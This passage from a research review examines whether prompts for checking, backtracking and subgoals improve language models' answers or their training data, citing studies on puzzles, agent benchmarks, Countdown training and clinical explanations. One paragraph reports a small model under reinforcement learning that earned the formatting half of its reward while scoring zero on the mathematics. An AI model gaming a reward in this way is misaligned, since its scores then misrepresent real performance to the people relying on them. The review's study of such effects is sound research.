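In Blocksworld, the check would reject only about 6 of the 40 right answers and catch 49 of the 60 wrong ones. To reach the final score of 55, the model would have had to repair between 31 and 43 per cent of the errors it caught. These rates are less certain because they imply a check accuracy of 82.4 per cent, but the reported accuracy is 71.8 per cent.

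Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a check is useful. GPT-4 correctly judged 72.4 per cent of the colourings, but rejecting every colouring would have been right 76.4 per cent of the time.

The Game of 24 rates look much better than the loop's result of 3 per cent, partly because GPT-4 judged its own answers less accurately than the constructed ones. It was right about only 71 of 100 of its own expressions. The published totals imply that at least 25 of its 29 mistakes were wrong answers that it accepted, and the loop stops as soon as the check accepts an answer.

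The format of the check also hurt performance, because the prompt asked only for the value of the expression and a verdict. When Stechly and colleagues told the model to reason step by step first, the check's accuracy rose from 87 to 99 per cent and the loop solved 32 puzzles instead of 3, but the check used 17 times as many output tokens. The loop still did six percentage points worse than with the sound verifier, although with 100 puzzles a gap of that size could be due to chance.

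Written reasoning did not raise scores on the other tasks. In graph colouring, the check still rejected 60 per cent of right answers, and the loop solved none of the problems. The Blocksworld score fell from 55 to 53. The instruction to reason worked best where checking takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

### Self-correction in newer models

Newer models can improve their answers by reviewing them without any outside help. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on several kinds of task in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* One was satisfiability (SAT), in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause of a formula holds. Finding such an assignment can be hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses.

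The other tasks in the table come from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. The middle columns show the share of wrong answers the model corrected and the share of right answers it changed to wrong ones, both calculated from the published counts. "Gemini Pro" means Gemini 3 Pro, except on HLE, where it means Gemini 2.5 Pro.

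| Task | Model | First accuracy (%) | Errors corrected (%) | Right answers spoiled (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 74 | 0 | 93.6 |
| SAT | Gemini Pro | 97.0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| BBEH, short answer | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.8 | 14 | 24 | 31.9 |
| BBEH, short answer | Gemini Pro | 80.9 | 9 | 0.5 | 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 | 20 | 38 | 34.5 |
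| BBEH, multiple choice | Gemini Pro | 84.0 | 25 | 3 | 85.1 |
| HLE, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 12 | 77 | 13.5 |
| HLE, multiple choice | Gemini Pro | 34.2 | 16 | 27 | 35.4 |

The SAT result is good evidence that an instruction to check can work, because the second prompt told the model to go through the clauses one by one and supplied no outside information. Stav and colleagues did not test whether the same instruction would have worked as well in the first prompt, which someone writing a cognitive-behaviour prompt would want to know.

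The gains elsewhere are harder to attribute to checking. On HLE, Haiku changed 17 of its 22 right answers to wrong ones, but its score still rose because it had so few right answers to lose. A model that replaces most of its right answers is answering again more than it is checking. On the short-answer BBEH tasks, the first prompt called the model "a precise short-answer engine", while the final prompt told it to go to "the reasoning and the final answer". Some of the gain may come from allowing the model to reason. The study also doesn't compare the method with a vote that uses the same amount of compute.

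A second pass mostly makes little difference to stronger models' accuracy. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, it lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on the MalAlgoQA question set from 84.21 to 83.14 per cent, averaged over five runs. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.78 to 96.36 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* shows how little a strong model can gain from correcting its own work. A DeepSeek model that got 94 per cent of its answers right corrected 16.7 per cent of its errors, a gain of one percentage point in accuracy. Asking GPT-3.5 to say where its error was lowered the share of errors it corrected from 26.8 to 15.5 per cent.

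### Why reasoning models gain less

One explanation is that reasoning models already check their work without being asked. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied how much the accuracy of 37 models on nine sets of problems would rise if a model kept making fresh attempts until a checker accepted one. The gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, and almost zero for Qwen3 and DeepSeek reasoning models. Those models wrote phrases such as "let me check" unprompted in 96 and 73 per cent of their answers respectively, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

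This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the model families differ in other ways and a model can write a phrase such as "let me check" without really checking. Lu and colleagues also found that models tend to accept wrong answers that resemble their own, so a checker from another model family helped more than self-checking.

The effect of a check also depends on what happens after it rejects an answer. The check in the earlier worked example catches 60 per cent of errors and flags 10 per cent of right answers, and it slightly lowered the accuracy of a model that was right 80 per cent of the time. Suppose a program instead discards each rejected answer and asks the model again from scratch. Out of every 100 answers, the check accepts 72 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so 90 per cent of accepted answers are right. This assumes every new attempt has the same 80 per cent chance of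 being right. The gain will be smaller if the model keeps failing on the same questions.

Checks also seem to be more useful in the middle of a model's reasoning than at the end, so a prompt that adds one more check at the end adds the less useful kind. In *ReasoningFlow*, each reasoning trace had an average of 19.1 checks in the middle and 6.1 checks of the final answer. Corrections in the middle were more likely to be right than the steps they replaced, and they often helped produce the right final answer. Checks at the end mostly restated the answer, whether it was right or wrong.

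Models also miss errors in their own text that they would catch elsewhere. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models handle the same error in their own output and in text from someone else, and calls the gap a "blind spot". The gap was 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that the average for 14 open models was 64.5 per cent, and that adding the word "Wait" cut it by 89.3 per cent. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that nine models corrected wrong claims more often when a label attributed the claims to another source.

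So a few words can sometimes trigger an ability the model already has. But a test that gives the model an error to correct can't measure how many right answers the same words would make it change to wrong ones.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) found that reasoning models were better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones when the problems were easier. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which uses difficult mathematics, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors more easily in solutions by Claude, the weakest of the three, than in solutions by the other two. Gemini was worst at spotting errors in its own solutions, while GPT-5 checked its own more reliably.

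The newer results don't show the steep losses of 2023. GPT-5.2 lost about one point, whereas Llama 2 had lost 18. The newer results still support the narrower finding that a separate review without outside information adds little for a model that already reasons well, unless the answer is easy to check. None of the newer studies repeated the graph-colouring test, so they don't show whether current models would still reject most correct colourings.

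### Storing several partial solutions

Tree of Thoughts, the search program described earlier, asks the model to judge partial solutions instead of finished ones. To make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, for instance, the model might first propose 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13. That position deserves a high rating because (13 − 9) × 6 = 24. The model might also propose 4 + 9 = 13, but no combination of the remaining 10, 13 and 13 makes 24.

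In the Game of 24, the program keeps several positions at each stage (breadth-first search), so it doesn't need to go back after a failure.

Stechly and colleagues compared Tree of Thoughts with simple resampling at similar cost. Tree of Thoughts cost $0.74 per puzzle, enough for about 150 chain-of-thought attempts. They had GPT-4 make 150 direct attempts at each puzzle and used a sound verifier to pick out a correct answer. This solved 70 per cent of the puzzles, close to the 74 per cent for Tree of Thoughts on the same set.

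The comparison is not exact. In Yao and colleagues' own experiment, the best of 100 chain-of-thought attempts was right on only 49 per cent of puzzles, so the two groups' prompts or versions of GPT-4 probably differed. Still, it suggests that a sound verifier and enough attempts can provide much of the search's advantage. Both methods had support that a single prompt doesn't provide. Tree of Thoughts used stored positions and the model's own ratings, while resampling stored nothing but used a program that does arithmetic to check the answers.

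### The Verify-Backtrack Loop

A more recent program, presented in *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026), does return to earlier goals. It was built for agents, which often discover a missed step only after an action fails. It extends ReAct, a common design in which the model repeatedly writes a thought, takes an action and receives the result.

The loop keeps a stack of goals, with the whole task at the bottom and the current goal on top. The model sees the task and the current goal, while the program keeps the rest. When a goal becomes active, an action fails or the situation changes, a separate call to the same model judges whether the goal still serves the task and whether the agent can attempt it now. After two failures in a row, another call diagnoses the cause. The program then follows fixed rules:

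| Judgement | What the program does |
|---|---|
| The goal is complete | Removes it and resumes the parent goal |
| The goal doesn't serve the task | Returns to the parent goal |
| A prerequisite is missing | Puts the prerequisite on top of the stack |
| The failure looks temporary | Tries again, up to a limit |
| The plan is wrong or can't progress | Returns to the parent goal |

In one test, the agent had to settle a shared dinner bill through a payment app. Its first call failed because it had not logged in. The program put "log in" on top of the stack, the agent logged in, and the remaining payments went through. Plain ReAct kept making unauthorised calls and wrongly formatted login attempts until it ran out of steps.

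The researchers compared the loop with ReAct and with ReflAct, which has the model reflect on its current state and its goal before each action but stores no goal stack. They ran the comparison on AppWorld (tasks in simulated apps), ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and ScienceWorld (simple laboratory procedures). The table shows success rates on the 417 harder AppWorld tasks and the 134 ALFWorld tasks.

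| Method (success, %) | AppWorld, Qwen3.5 9B | AppWorld, GPT-4o | AppWorld, DeepSeek V3.2 | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5 9B | ALFWorld, GPT-4o | ALFWorld, DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 8.6 | 30.2 | 56.1 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 84.3 |
| ReflAct | 13.2 | 28.5 | 48.7 | 86.6 | 93.3 | 86.6 |
| Full loop | 30.7 | 31.7 | 60.0 | 87.3 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| Loop without verification | 28.1 | 29.5 | 52.5 | 76.1 | 93.3 | 87.3 |
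| Loop without diagnosis | 28.5 | 26.6 | 51.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | 81.3 |

The full loop did best for every model on every benchmark, including ScienceWorld, where it beat ReAct by 7 to 14 points. On AppWorld, Qwen's success rate more than tripled, but GPT-4o solved only 6 more of the 417 tasks.

ReflAct is the method most similar to a prompt instruction. On ALFWorld, it did nearly as well as the full loop with two of the three models, solving one fewer task with Qwen and two fewer with GPT-4o. On AppWorld, reflection without a stack lowered DeepSeek's score by more than 7 points. Every method received the same error messages from the environment, so outside feedback alone can't explain the differences between them.

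The stack didn't help reliably on its own either. When either verification or diagnosis was missing, the loop often did worse than plain ReAct. Qwen on AppWorld was an exception, keeping about 20 of its 22 points of gain without either one of the two. That gain most likely came from inserting missing prerequisites, since both parts can do this.

The operation counts support the same conclusion. On AppWorld, the program inserted a prerequisite in 34 to 94 per cent of episodes, depending on the model and the difficulty, but returned to a parent goal in only 4 to 27 per cent. The verification prompt also gave the model a hint at the bottom of the stack, where it told the model to look only for a missing login step, a frequent prerequisite in AppWorld. The baselines' worked examples also included a login, but those methods had no separate call to remind the model of it.

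Extra computation doesn't explain Qwen's result on AppWorld. The loop used twice as many tokens as ReAct, but two ReAct attempts at each task could solve at most 17.3 per cent of tasks, even if someone always picked the successful attempt. On ScienceWorld the loop raised Qwen's success rate from 33 to 47 per cent but used 2.4 times as many tokens, so repeated ReAct attempts with a good checker might have done as well.

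The experiments did not measure how much backtracking itself contributed. Liu, Kang and colleagues did not test a version that could insert prerequisites but never return to a parent goal. Ebouky and colleagues' backtracking tool also gave the model extra calls, so the effect of backtracking can't be separated from the effect of those calls. One of the loop's successes did involve returning to a parent goal. The agent had to request $13 from a contact. After two failed attempts to search for her, it went back to the original goal and sent the request. In the same task, ReflAct sent her money instead of requesting it. The loop couldn't have reversed that mistake, because it backtracks only in its plan and does not undo completed actions.

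## When the prompts are used to train models

A prompt that adds little to a single answer may still be useful for generating training text. A developer can have a strong model solve thousands of problems using subgoals, checks and backtracking, then train a smaller model on the results. The relevant measure is then the text's downstream performance, which here means the accuracy of the trained model. A developer can also use an instruction directly in training, by putting it at the top of every problem the model practises on.

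### Teaching a small model to search

The best-known experiments, by Gandhi and colleagues, started from a difference between two models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each has about 3 billion parameters, and both initially scored low at Countdown, a game like the Game of 24 but with a changing target. For example, if the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

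Both models then went through the same reinforcement learning. Each model wrote several attempts at each puzzle, a program scored them, and the training made the model more likely to write text like the better attempts. After 250 steps, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of puzzles and Llama about 30.

Qwen's scores jumped at around step 30, as its responses grew longer and it verified and backtracked more. Llama did little of either at any point. Before training, Qwen already showed all four behaviours more often than Llama. The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. If a model never backtracks, none of its successful attempts include backtracking, so training can't reward it.

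The two models differ in many other ways, so Gandhi and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the models' behaviour first, a step they call priming. To make each of five datasets, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve 1,200 puzzles under prompts that named the behaviours to use and forbade the rest. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 of these solutions and then ran the same reinforcement learning. They used three other datasets as controls.

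| What Llama saw before reinforcement learning | Countdown result afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | About 30% |
| Solutions with empty reasoning | About 30–35% |
| Placeholder symbols, as long as the four-behaviour traces | About 30–35% |
| Backtracking, alone or with one other behaviour | Substantial improvement |
| All four behaviours | Similar to Qwen or better |
| All four behaviours, wrong solutions only | The same as with correct solutions |

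The placeholder control most directly tests the rival explanation that longer text helps only by allowing extra computation. Llama had the same room to compute but gained almost nothing. Qwen even performed worse after priming with empty reasoning, and stopped exploring the behaviours it had started with.

The surprising result with wrong solutions probably means that the priming taught Llama how to search, and the later training, which mainly rewarded correct answers, taught it which searches succeed. Wrong solutions could still do harm when a model is only trained to imitate them, because it never gets that correction.

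All five behaviour datasets included backtracking, so the experiment can't show whether verification, subgoals or backward chaining would have been enough without it. After priming with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning increased Llama's backtracking and verification but reduced its subgoal setting and backward chaining. Those two behaviours persisted when the priming had paired them only with backtracking.

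Even a useful behaviour can disappear from a model's written output. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A count of explicit checks would then fall, even though the model was still in effect checking its attempts.

### The rewritten web mathematics

Because the priming solutions were for Countdown, Llama might have learned tricks specific to that game. Gandhi and colleagues therefore turned to OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. They randomly sampled 200,000 documents from it and a similar collection, and found that backtracking and verification were rare even in mathematical writing.

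A larger Qwen model sorted documents into a set that showed the behaviours and a control set that hardly did. It then rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, with 8.3 million tokens in each set. Llama continued its general training on one of the two sets before the Countdown training. With the behaviour-rich set it matched the smaller Qwen model, and with the control set it improved only a little.

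The paper's main text describes the rewriting as preserving whatever behaviours the documents already had. According to its appendix, however, the prompt for the behaviour-rich set also told the rewriter to include the behaviours, but the control prompt did not. The two sets therefore differed in both their source documents and the rewriting instruction. This makes the experiment a weaker test of natural web text, but more relevant to this report because it compares training data written with and without an instruction to include cognitive behaviours.

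These experiments show an effect on learning rather than showing that an instruction improves a finished model. Claude received the instructions, but the measured gain was in Llama, and it depended on a further round of training that could select among the behaviours Llama had learned. The evidence also comes from one number game and two small models, and Gandhi and colleagues expect the useful behaviours to vary with the task.

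### The same instruction at answer time and in training

Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, compared the two uses of an instruction directly, testing five known styles of prompt on Qwen2.5-7B. For each style, they gave the model, without further training, the instruction along with the test question. They also trained the model with reinforcement learning on about 30,000 mathematics problems, placing the instruction above each problem.

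The table shows average accuracy on five tests: two mathematics competitions (AIME and AMC), the MATH-500 set, graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and programming tasks. The untrained model scored 40.6 per cent with no instruction.

| Instruction | What the model should write first | At answer time only (%) | During training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Step-by-step thoughts | 39.3 | 47.0 |
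| Planning | A plan, then its execution | 37.9 | 45.6 |
| Code | A program for the problem | 37.5 | 46.6 |
| Knowledge | Relevant facts and formulas | 40.2 | 44.0 |
| Examples | Use of examples that the prompt doesn't contain | 26.1 | 47.6 |

Every instruction lowered the average score when it was given at answer time. The large drop with the examples prompt came entirely from the programming tasks, where the model's output was unusable and scored zero. On the other four tests, the average with that prompt was almost the same as with no instruction (32.6 per cent in both cases).

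On the science questions, the untrained model scored 24.24 per cent and wrote 534.29 tokens on average with each of the five instructions and with none. These identical figures suggest that the instruction never reached the model on that test, but leaving the test out doesn't change the direction of the result.

The gains over the untrained model in the right-hand column combine the effect of the instructions with the effect of training on 30,000 problems. The study can't separate the two because it has no model trained on the same problems without one of the five instructions. A fairer comparison is between the five trained models, which score within 3.6 points of each other. The examples prompt leads ordinary reasoning by 0.6 points, which is less than the 0.7 points that solving one more AIME problem would add to the average.

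Taveekitworachai and colleagues also charted how often the four behaviours appeared. Backward chaining was the most common in every condition, including the model with no instruction. Instructions at answer time generally made it more common, while training made it rarer except with the planning prompt. The trained models showed fewer of the four behaviours overall than the prompted ones but scored higher, and across the conditions, higher counts did not reliably go with higher accuracy.

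The models also did not always learn the behavior named in the instruction. The planning model wrote numbered plans and carried them out. The model trained with the examples prompt scored best and wrote the shortest responses, but it showed the fewest signs of using examples and mostly reasoned step by step. The model trained to write code often solved the problem in prose and then added a comment saying that no code was necessary.

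Weaker models did worse. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 31.9 per cent before training, 24.5 after training with the reasoning instruction and 13.2 after training with the planning instruction. The model trained with the planning instruction scored zero on all three mathematics tests. Half of the reward was for the right answer and half for putting the text between the right tags, and the model had learned to use the tags correctly without getting the answers right. In the Countdown experiments, the reward for correct formatting was only a tenth of that for a correct answer.

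### Writing problems with reasoning

Instructions can also shape the problems a model trains on. In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-4B write new problems, with answers, modelled on a small set of hard ones. They then used reinforcement learning on these problems to train the model's base version, which had received no instruction training, and tested it on three mathematics sets and GPQA.

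| How Qwen3-4B wrote the training set | Problems | Trained model's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 36.1 |
| Questions and answers without reasoning | 5,000 | 42.7 |
| Questions without reasoning, answers with it | 5,000 | 49.5 |
| The same, filtered by vote | 3,467 | 53.6 |
| Questions and answers with reasoning | 5,000 | 53.0 |
| The same, filtered by vote | 4,034 | 55.1 |
| The same, filtered by agreement with the first answer | 2,926 | 57.2 |

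The vote filter has the model answer each new problem several times and drops the problem if no answer gets at least half the votes. The last filter drops the problem if the most common answer differs from the one the model gave when it invented the problem.

Reasoning raised the trained model's accuracy by 10.3 points, 6.8 of which came from reasoning about the answers. That makes sense, because training rewards the model for matching the stored answer. If that answer is wrong, the model gets no reward for solving the problem correctly.

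Reasoning about the questions added another 3.5 points, but this advantage fell to 1.5 when both sets went through the vote filter. Filtering the plainly written questions worked about as well as writing them with reasoning (53.6 against 53.0 per cent). Much of the longer prompt's benefit therefore seems to come from producing fewer broken problems, which a filter can also remove.

The instructions don't mention backtracking or working back from the goal, so this comparison was between chain-of-thought prompts and plain ones. For open-ended tasks such as writing, Yu and colleagues used a prompt closer to subgoal setting. They told the model to list what two sample requests had in common, make a plan and then write a new request. A Llama model trained on those requests averaged 53.9 on two tests in which other language models judge the responses, compared with 47.4 when trained on requests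 written without a plan and 46.8 when trained on requests from real users.

### Training on reversed questions

*Reverse Thinking Makes LLMs Stronger Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces RevThink, a method that adds a form of backward reasoning to the training data. A teacher model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, solves a question, writes a reversed version and solves that too. For example, "John has 3 apples and Emma has 2, so how many do they have together?" becomes a question that gives the total of 5 and asks how many John has. A smaller student model then learns to answer the original question, write the reversed one and answer it. At test time, the student only answers ordinary questions.

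This differs from backward chaining, in which the solver doesn't yet have the answer. Reversing a solved question is closer to a check.

On eight sets of questions, a Mistral student with 7 billion parameters averaged 50.6 per cent accuracy without training, 56.1 after imitating the teacher's ordinary solutions and 63.2 with RevThink. The strongest rival method, which gave the student a second correct solution to each question, reached 57.5. RevThink's lead over that method was 5.7 points, but it would be 3.5 without one set of questions about dates, on which RevThink scored 70.4 per cent and the rival 49.1. On competition mathematics, the lead was half a point.

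The teacher also checked its own data and discarded a pair when the answer to the reversed question was wrong or did not match the original question. Without this check, the student's accuracy fell from 71.0 to 68.6 per cent on a set of yes-or-no questions, from 60.9 to 59.8 on grade-school mathematics and from 48.6 to 47.6 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

Checking the data raised accuracy in all three comparisons, but only by roughly one to two points. The mathematics gain amounts to about 15 problems out of 1,319. On the yes-or-no questions, the paper reports RevThink's accuracy as 71.0 per cent in one place and 73.4 per cent in another, a difference as large as the largest gain from checking.

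Training the student model only on answers to reversed questions, even with sound reasoning, did worse than any other combination and sometimes left the model worse than before training. Chen and colleagues suggest that the reversed questions are too unlike the test questions to be the only training data.

### Data prompts that name the behaviours

Other researchers have written the four behaviours into prompts for producing or selecting training data. The example closest to a cognitive-behaviour prompt is in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, which follows the procedure of Gandhi and colleagues. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite 2,000 finished traces from a model that reasons with code, using a prompt that asked for the behaviours. They kept the 1,915 rewritten traces that ended in the right answer.

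Verification, subgoal decomposition and backward chaining then appeared in every trace, but backtracking rose by only three percentage points, possibly because Claude was rewriting finished solutions, which contain few failed attempts to backtrack from. The researchers produced the set for fine-tuning, but these counts of behaviors in the text are not evidence of how accurate a model trained on it would be.

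*DESIGNER* (2025), by contrast, uses the behaviours to select text. It gives a prompt for scoring web pages out of five, with one point for any reasoning and one for each of the four behaviours. The score helps to choose source material for training questions. The paper doesn't compare training on high-scoring pages with training on low-scoring ones.

Three projects build similar patterns into data that they do use for training:

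- *SkillFactory* (2025) assembles traces from a model's own attempts and its reflections on them, and keeps a reflection only if it judges the attempt correctly. The model trains on these traces before reinforcement learning.
- *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) has a teacher criticise each first answer and revise the wrong ones. It keeps only traces that end correctly, unlike the wrong-solution set in the Countdown experiments.
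- *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025) fine-tunes search agents on traces that show all of another four behaviours, chosen for web search, and then applies reinforcement learning. It picks these traces from Gemini's output after the fact.

None of these three designs compares a prompt that names the behaviours with a naive one. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) does compare its prompts with a naive one, and trains and tests RoBERTa, a small language model, on the output of each. But it uses tasks such as judging sentiment and labelling parts of speech, and its prompts don't ask for the four behaviours.

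In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison of prompts for rewriting web text, generating over a trillion tokens. Models trained on text rewritten as tables, mathematics problems, question lists or tutorials did better than models trained on carefully selected web pages. Format alone can therefore affect performance, so an experiment on behaviours needs to hold it fixed. The web-mathematics experiment did this by using the same format for both of its sets.

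The most detailed results on trained models come from questions about images. In *Long Grounded Thoughts*, Acuna, Yang and colleagues (2026) had one model draft a solution and a reasoning model continue it. Traces for their hardest problems averaged 1.99 behaviours, compared with 0.65 in an earlier dataset. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.716 after fine-tuning on their data and 0.757 after further reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone peaked at 0.695, then got worse with more data.

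This is the same pattern as in Countdown on a larger scale, but it's hard to attribute the result to the behaviours because the new dataset also had different problems, different teacher models and many more examples than the old one. The run that reached 0.757 fine-tuned on 750,000 examples, the size of the easier part of the dataset, where traces averaged only 0.80 behaviours. If the run used that part, it gained little from the large increase in behaviours.

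### When a student copies the detours

Training a model to imitate exploration can do harm. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They kept only solutions with correct answers and fine-tuned four student models on each reasoning model's solutions, without reinforcement learning afterwards. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

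| Student | Trained on R1 traces (%) | Trained on gpt-oss traces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

The student models learned to predict R1's text more accurately than gpt-oss's, but they solved fewer problems after training on R1's text. Neither longer training nor a higher limit on answer length eliminated the difference in problems solved.

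Li and colleagues had another model label each step in the traces. In R1's traces, 33.3 per cent of steps proposed a new approach and 62.0 per cent continued the current one. For gpt-oss, the figures were 22.5 and 74.6 per cent. R1 was also more likely to follow one proposal directly with another, without working through the first. Models trained on R1's traces learned to do this too, and sometimes proposed an approach again after it had already failed.

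To test whether the branching was the cause, they sorted R1's traces by how many steps contained words such as "Perhaps" and "Alternatively". Qwen3 8B averaged 59.6 per cent after training on the half with the fewest such steps, 57.4 after training on the full set, and 56.2 after training on the half with the most.

Length doesn't explain this result. Removing the fifth of traces with the most branching raised the average to 59.4 per cent, while removing the longest fifth lowered it to 54.5. But the longest traces probably belong to the hardest problems, so removing them may also remove the most useful training examples. Filtering closed less than half of Qwen3 8B's gap to gpt-oss, so something besides branching must also account for the difference between the two teachers.

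The harm came from proposing ideas and not following them through. It can't be attributed to checking or backtracking, which Li and colleagues labelled separately and which together made up only about 5 per cent of R1's steps and 3 per cent of gpt-oss's. A prompt that says "if a path fails, try another" asks the model to switch only after a path fails, but a model that switches too readily in response could produce this kind of trace.

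This seems to conflict with the Countdown result, where Llama's problem was too little exploration. But after imitation, Llama went through reinforcement learning, which strengthened the behaviours that led to right answers and weakened others. The models trained on R1's traces had no such stage, so they kept useful and useless exploration alike. They also learned from half a million long traces, while Llama learned from a thousand short ones. Nobody has yet run both stages on both kinds of data, so this explanation remains a guess.

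### Why better-looking data can train a worse model

A model trained on generated reasoning can learn its wording without the skill, so counting behaviours in the text, or having a clinician rate it, does not show what the model will learn. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) tracked a model through fine-tuning and counted words that signal checking and backtracking. After ten steps, the model's responses were 29 per cent longer, but its accuracy had risen only from 37.5 to 38.4 per cent, and verification words were more frequent in wrong responses than in right ones. Later in training, verification was more often associated with right responses, and the strongest versions of the model explored less.

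The text can also be good but unsuitable for a particular student model. In one test by Acuna and colleagues, training on short reasoning gave worse results than training on bare answers, and only the long traces helped. They blame the poor quality of the short reasoning, which came from a weaker model. Someone comparing the datasets by eye would probably still have preferred the short reasoning to the bare answers.

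A third problem is that the training data can become repetitive. When Acuna and colleagues examined why an earlier method stopped improving with more data, they found that its questions were repeatedly about the same prominent objects in each picture. Each question was acceptable on its own, but the model learned little from later questions that it had not learned from earlier ones. A fixed list of behaviours could make reasoning traces repetitive in the same way, and rating the traces one at a time would not reveal it.

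A direct test of cognitive-behaviour prompts for training data would have one teacher model solve the same problems under a plain prompt, a chain-of-thought prompt and a cognitive-behaviour prompt. All three sets of solutions would go through the same filter for correct answers and contain the same number of problems and tokens. Several copies of the same student model would then be trained on each set, with and without reinforcement learning afterwards, and tested on problems that don't resemble the training problems. The experiment with rewritten web mathematics comes closest to this, but its two training sets were made from different documents and its only test was Countdown.

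## Expert ratings in medicine, teaching and other single fields

Testing generated reasoning by training a student model on it is slow and expensive, so many researchers have experts in the field or a program score the text instead. High scores are a good sign, but they can reflect an answer's layout and level of detail as much as its correctness.

### Explaining a decision already made

Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology*, wanted text for training medical AI. Medical records show what doctors decided but rarely why, so the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 write the missing reasoning for 200 fertility patients. They gave the model each patient's details and the doctors' diagnosis and treatment plan, and asked it to explain how the details led to those decisions. Because the prompt already contained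 the right answer, the study couldn't measure whether any prompt helped the model find it.

The researchers compared three prompts that differed only in their examples. The zero-shot prompt had none. The second had five randomly chosen examples with brief expert explanations, all of them about in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The third had six examples that physicians had picked to cover the main types of treatment, with every critical step explained. No prompt was built around named behaviours such as checking or backtracking, so the study is more useful as a test of graders than of prompts of that kind.

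Two fertility specialists scored every explanation from 1 to 5 on three scales, without knowing which prompt had produced it. GPT-4o scored the same explanations by the same criteria.

| Mean score out of 5 | No examples | Random examples | Chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, logic and clarity | 4.18 | 4.31 | 4.56 |
| Doctors, use of key information | 4.30 | 4.42 | 4.66 |
| Doctors, clinical accuracy | 3.85 | 3.91 | 4.18 |
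| GPT-4o, logic and clarity | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| GPT-4o, use of key information | 3.98 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| GPT-4o, clinical accuracy | 3.96 | 3.98 | 3.98 |

The doctors scored explanations significantly higher on every scale when the prompt included chosen examples than when it included random examples or none. Compared with no examples, random examples significantly raised the scores for clarity and use of information, although according to the abstract they gave no significant improvement. Their gain in clinical accuracy was too small to be statistically significant.

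GPT-4o gave almost every explanation a 4. A developer who relied on it to choose a prompt would have concluded that all three were equally good. A different grading prompt or a newer model might do better, but the study tried only one grading prompt and one model.

The doctors' scores seem to reflect some real medical differences. In one case, both partners carried a harmful variant of the same gene and needed genetic testing of their embryos. That test requires doctors to inject a sperm into each egg, so that stray DNA doesn't contaminate the sample. Given no examples or randomly chosen ones, the model wrote that ordinary IVF would do because the man's semen was normal. It avoided this mistake only when the prompt included chosen examples. One case can't show how much of the overall difference came from such errors and how much from thin explanations.

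Liu and colleagues point out that they can't tell from their design why the chosen examples worked, because those examples were more detailed and varied than the random ones, and there was one more of them. The researchers also didn't train a model on the explanations.

### Who rates, and on what scale

The two specialists' scores were within one point of each other at least 88 per cent of the time on every scale. This shows less agreement than it seems to, because most scores were 4 or 5, and two people choosing between 4 and 5 at random would always be within a point of each other. Averages over 200 cases can still detect a difference of 0.3 points, so the ranking of the prompts probably reflects these two doctors' judgement rather than chance. But they work at the same medical centre, and specialists trained elsewhere might value different things in an explanation.

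The choice of raters can greatly change scores. In *Comparative Evaluation and Performance of Large Language Models in Clinical Infection Control*, doctors gave the models' answers an adjusted average of 38.8 points and nurses gave them 32.1. Senior doctors' ratings averaged 42.4 and junior doctors' 35.2. A structured prompt raised the total score slightly, mainly because raters thought the evidence was better. It didn't significantly improve the scores for coherence, usefulness or how easily staff could act on the advice.

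Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers assessing clinical reasoning have each written a rubric for their own study. An average of 4.5 on one rubric may indicate weaker reasoning than an average of 4.0 on another.

### When to see a doctor

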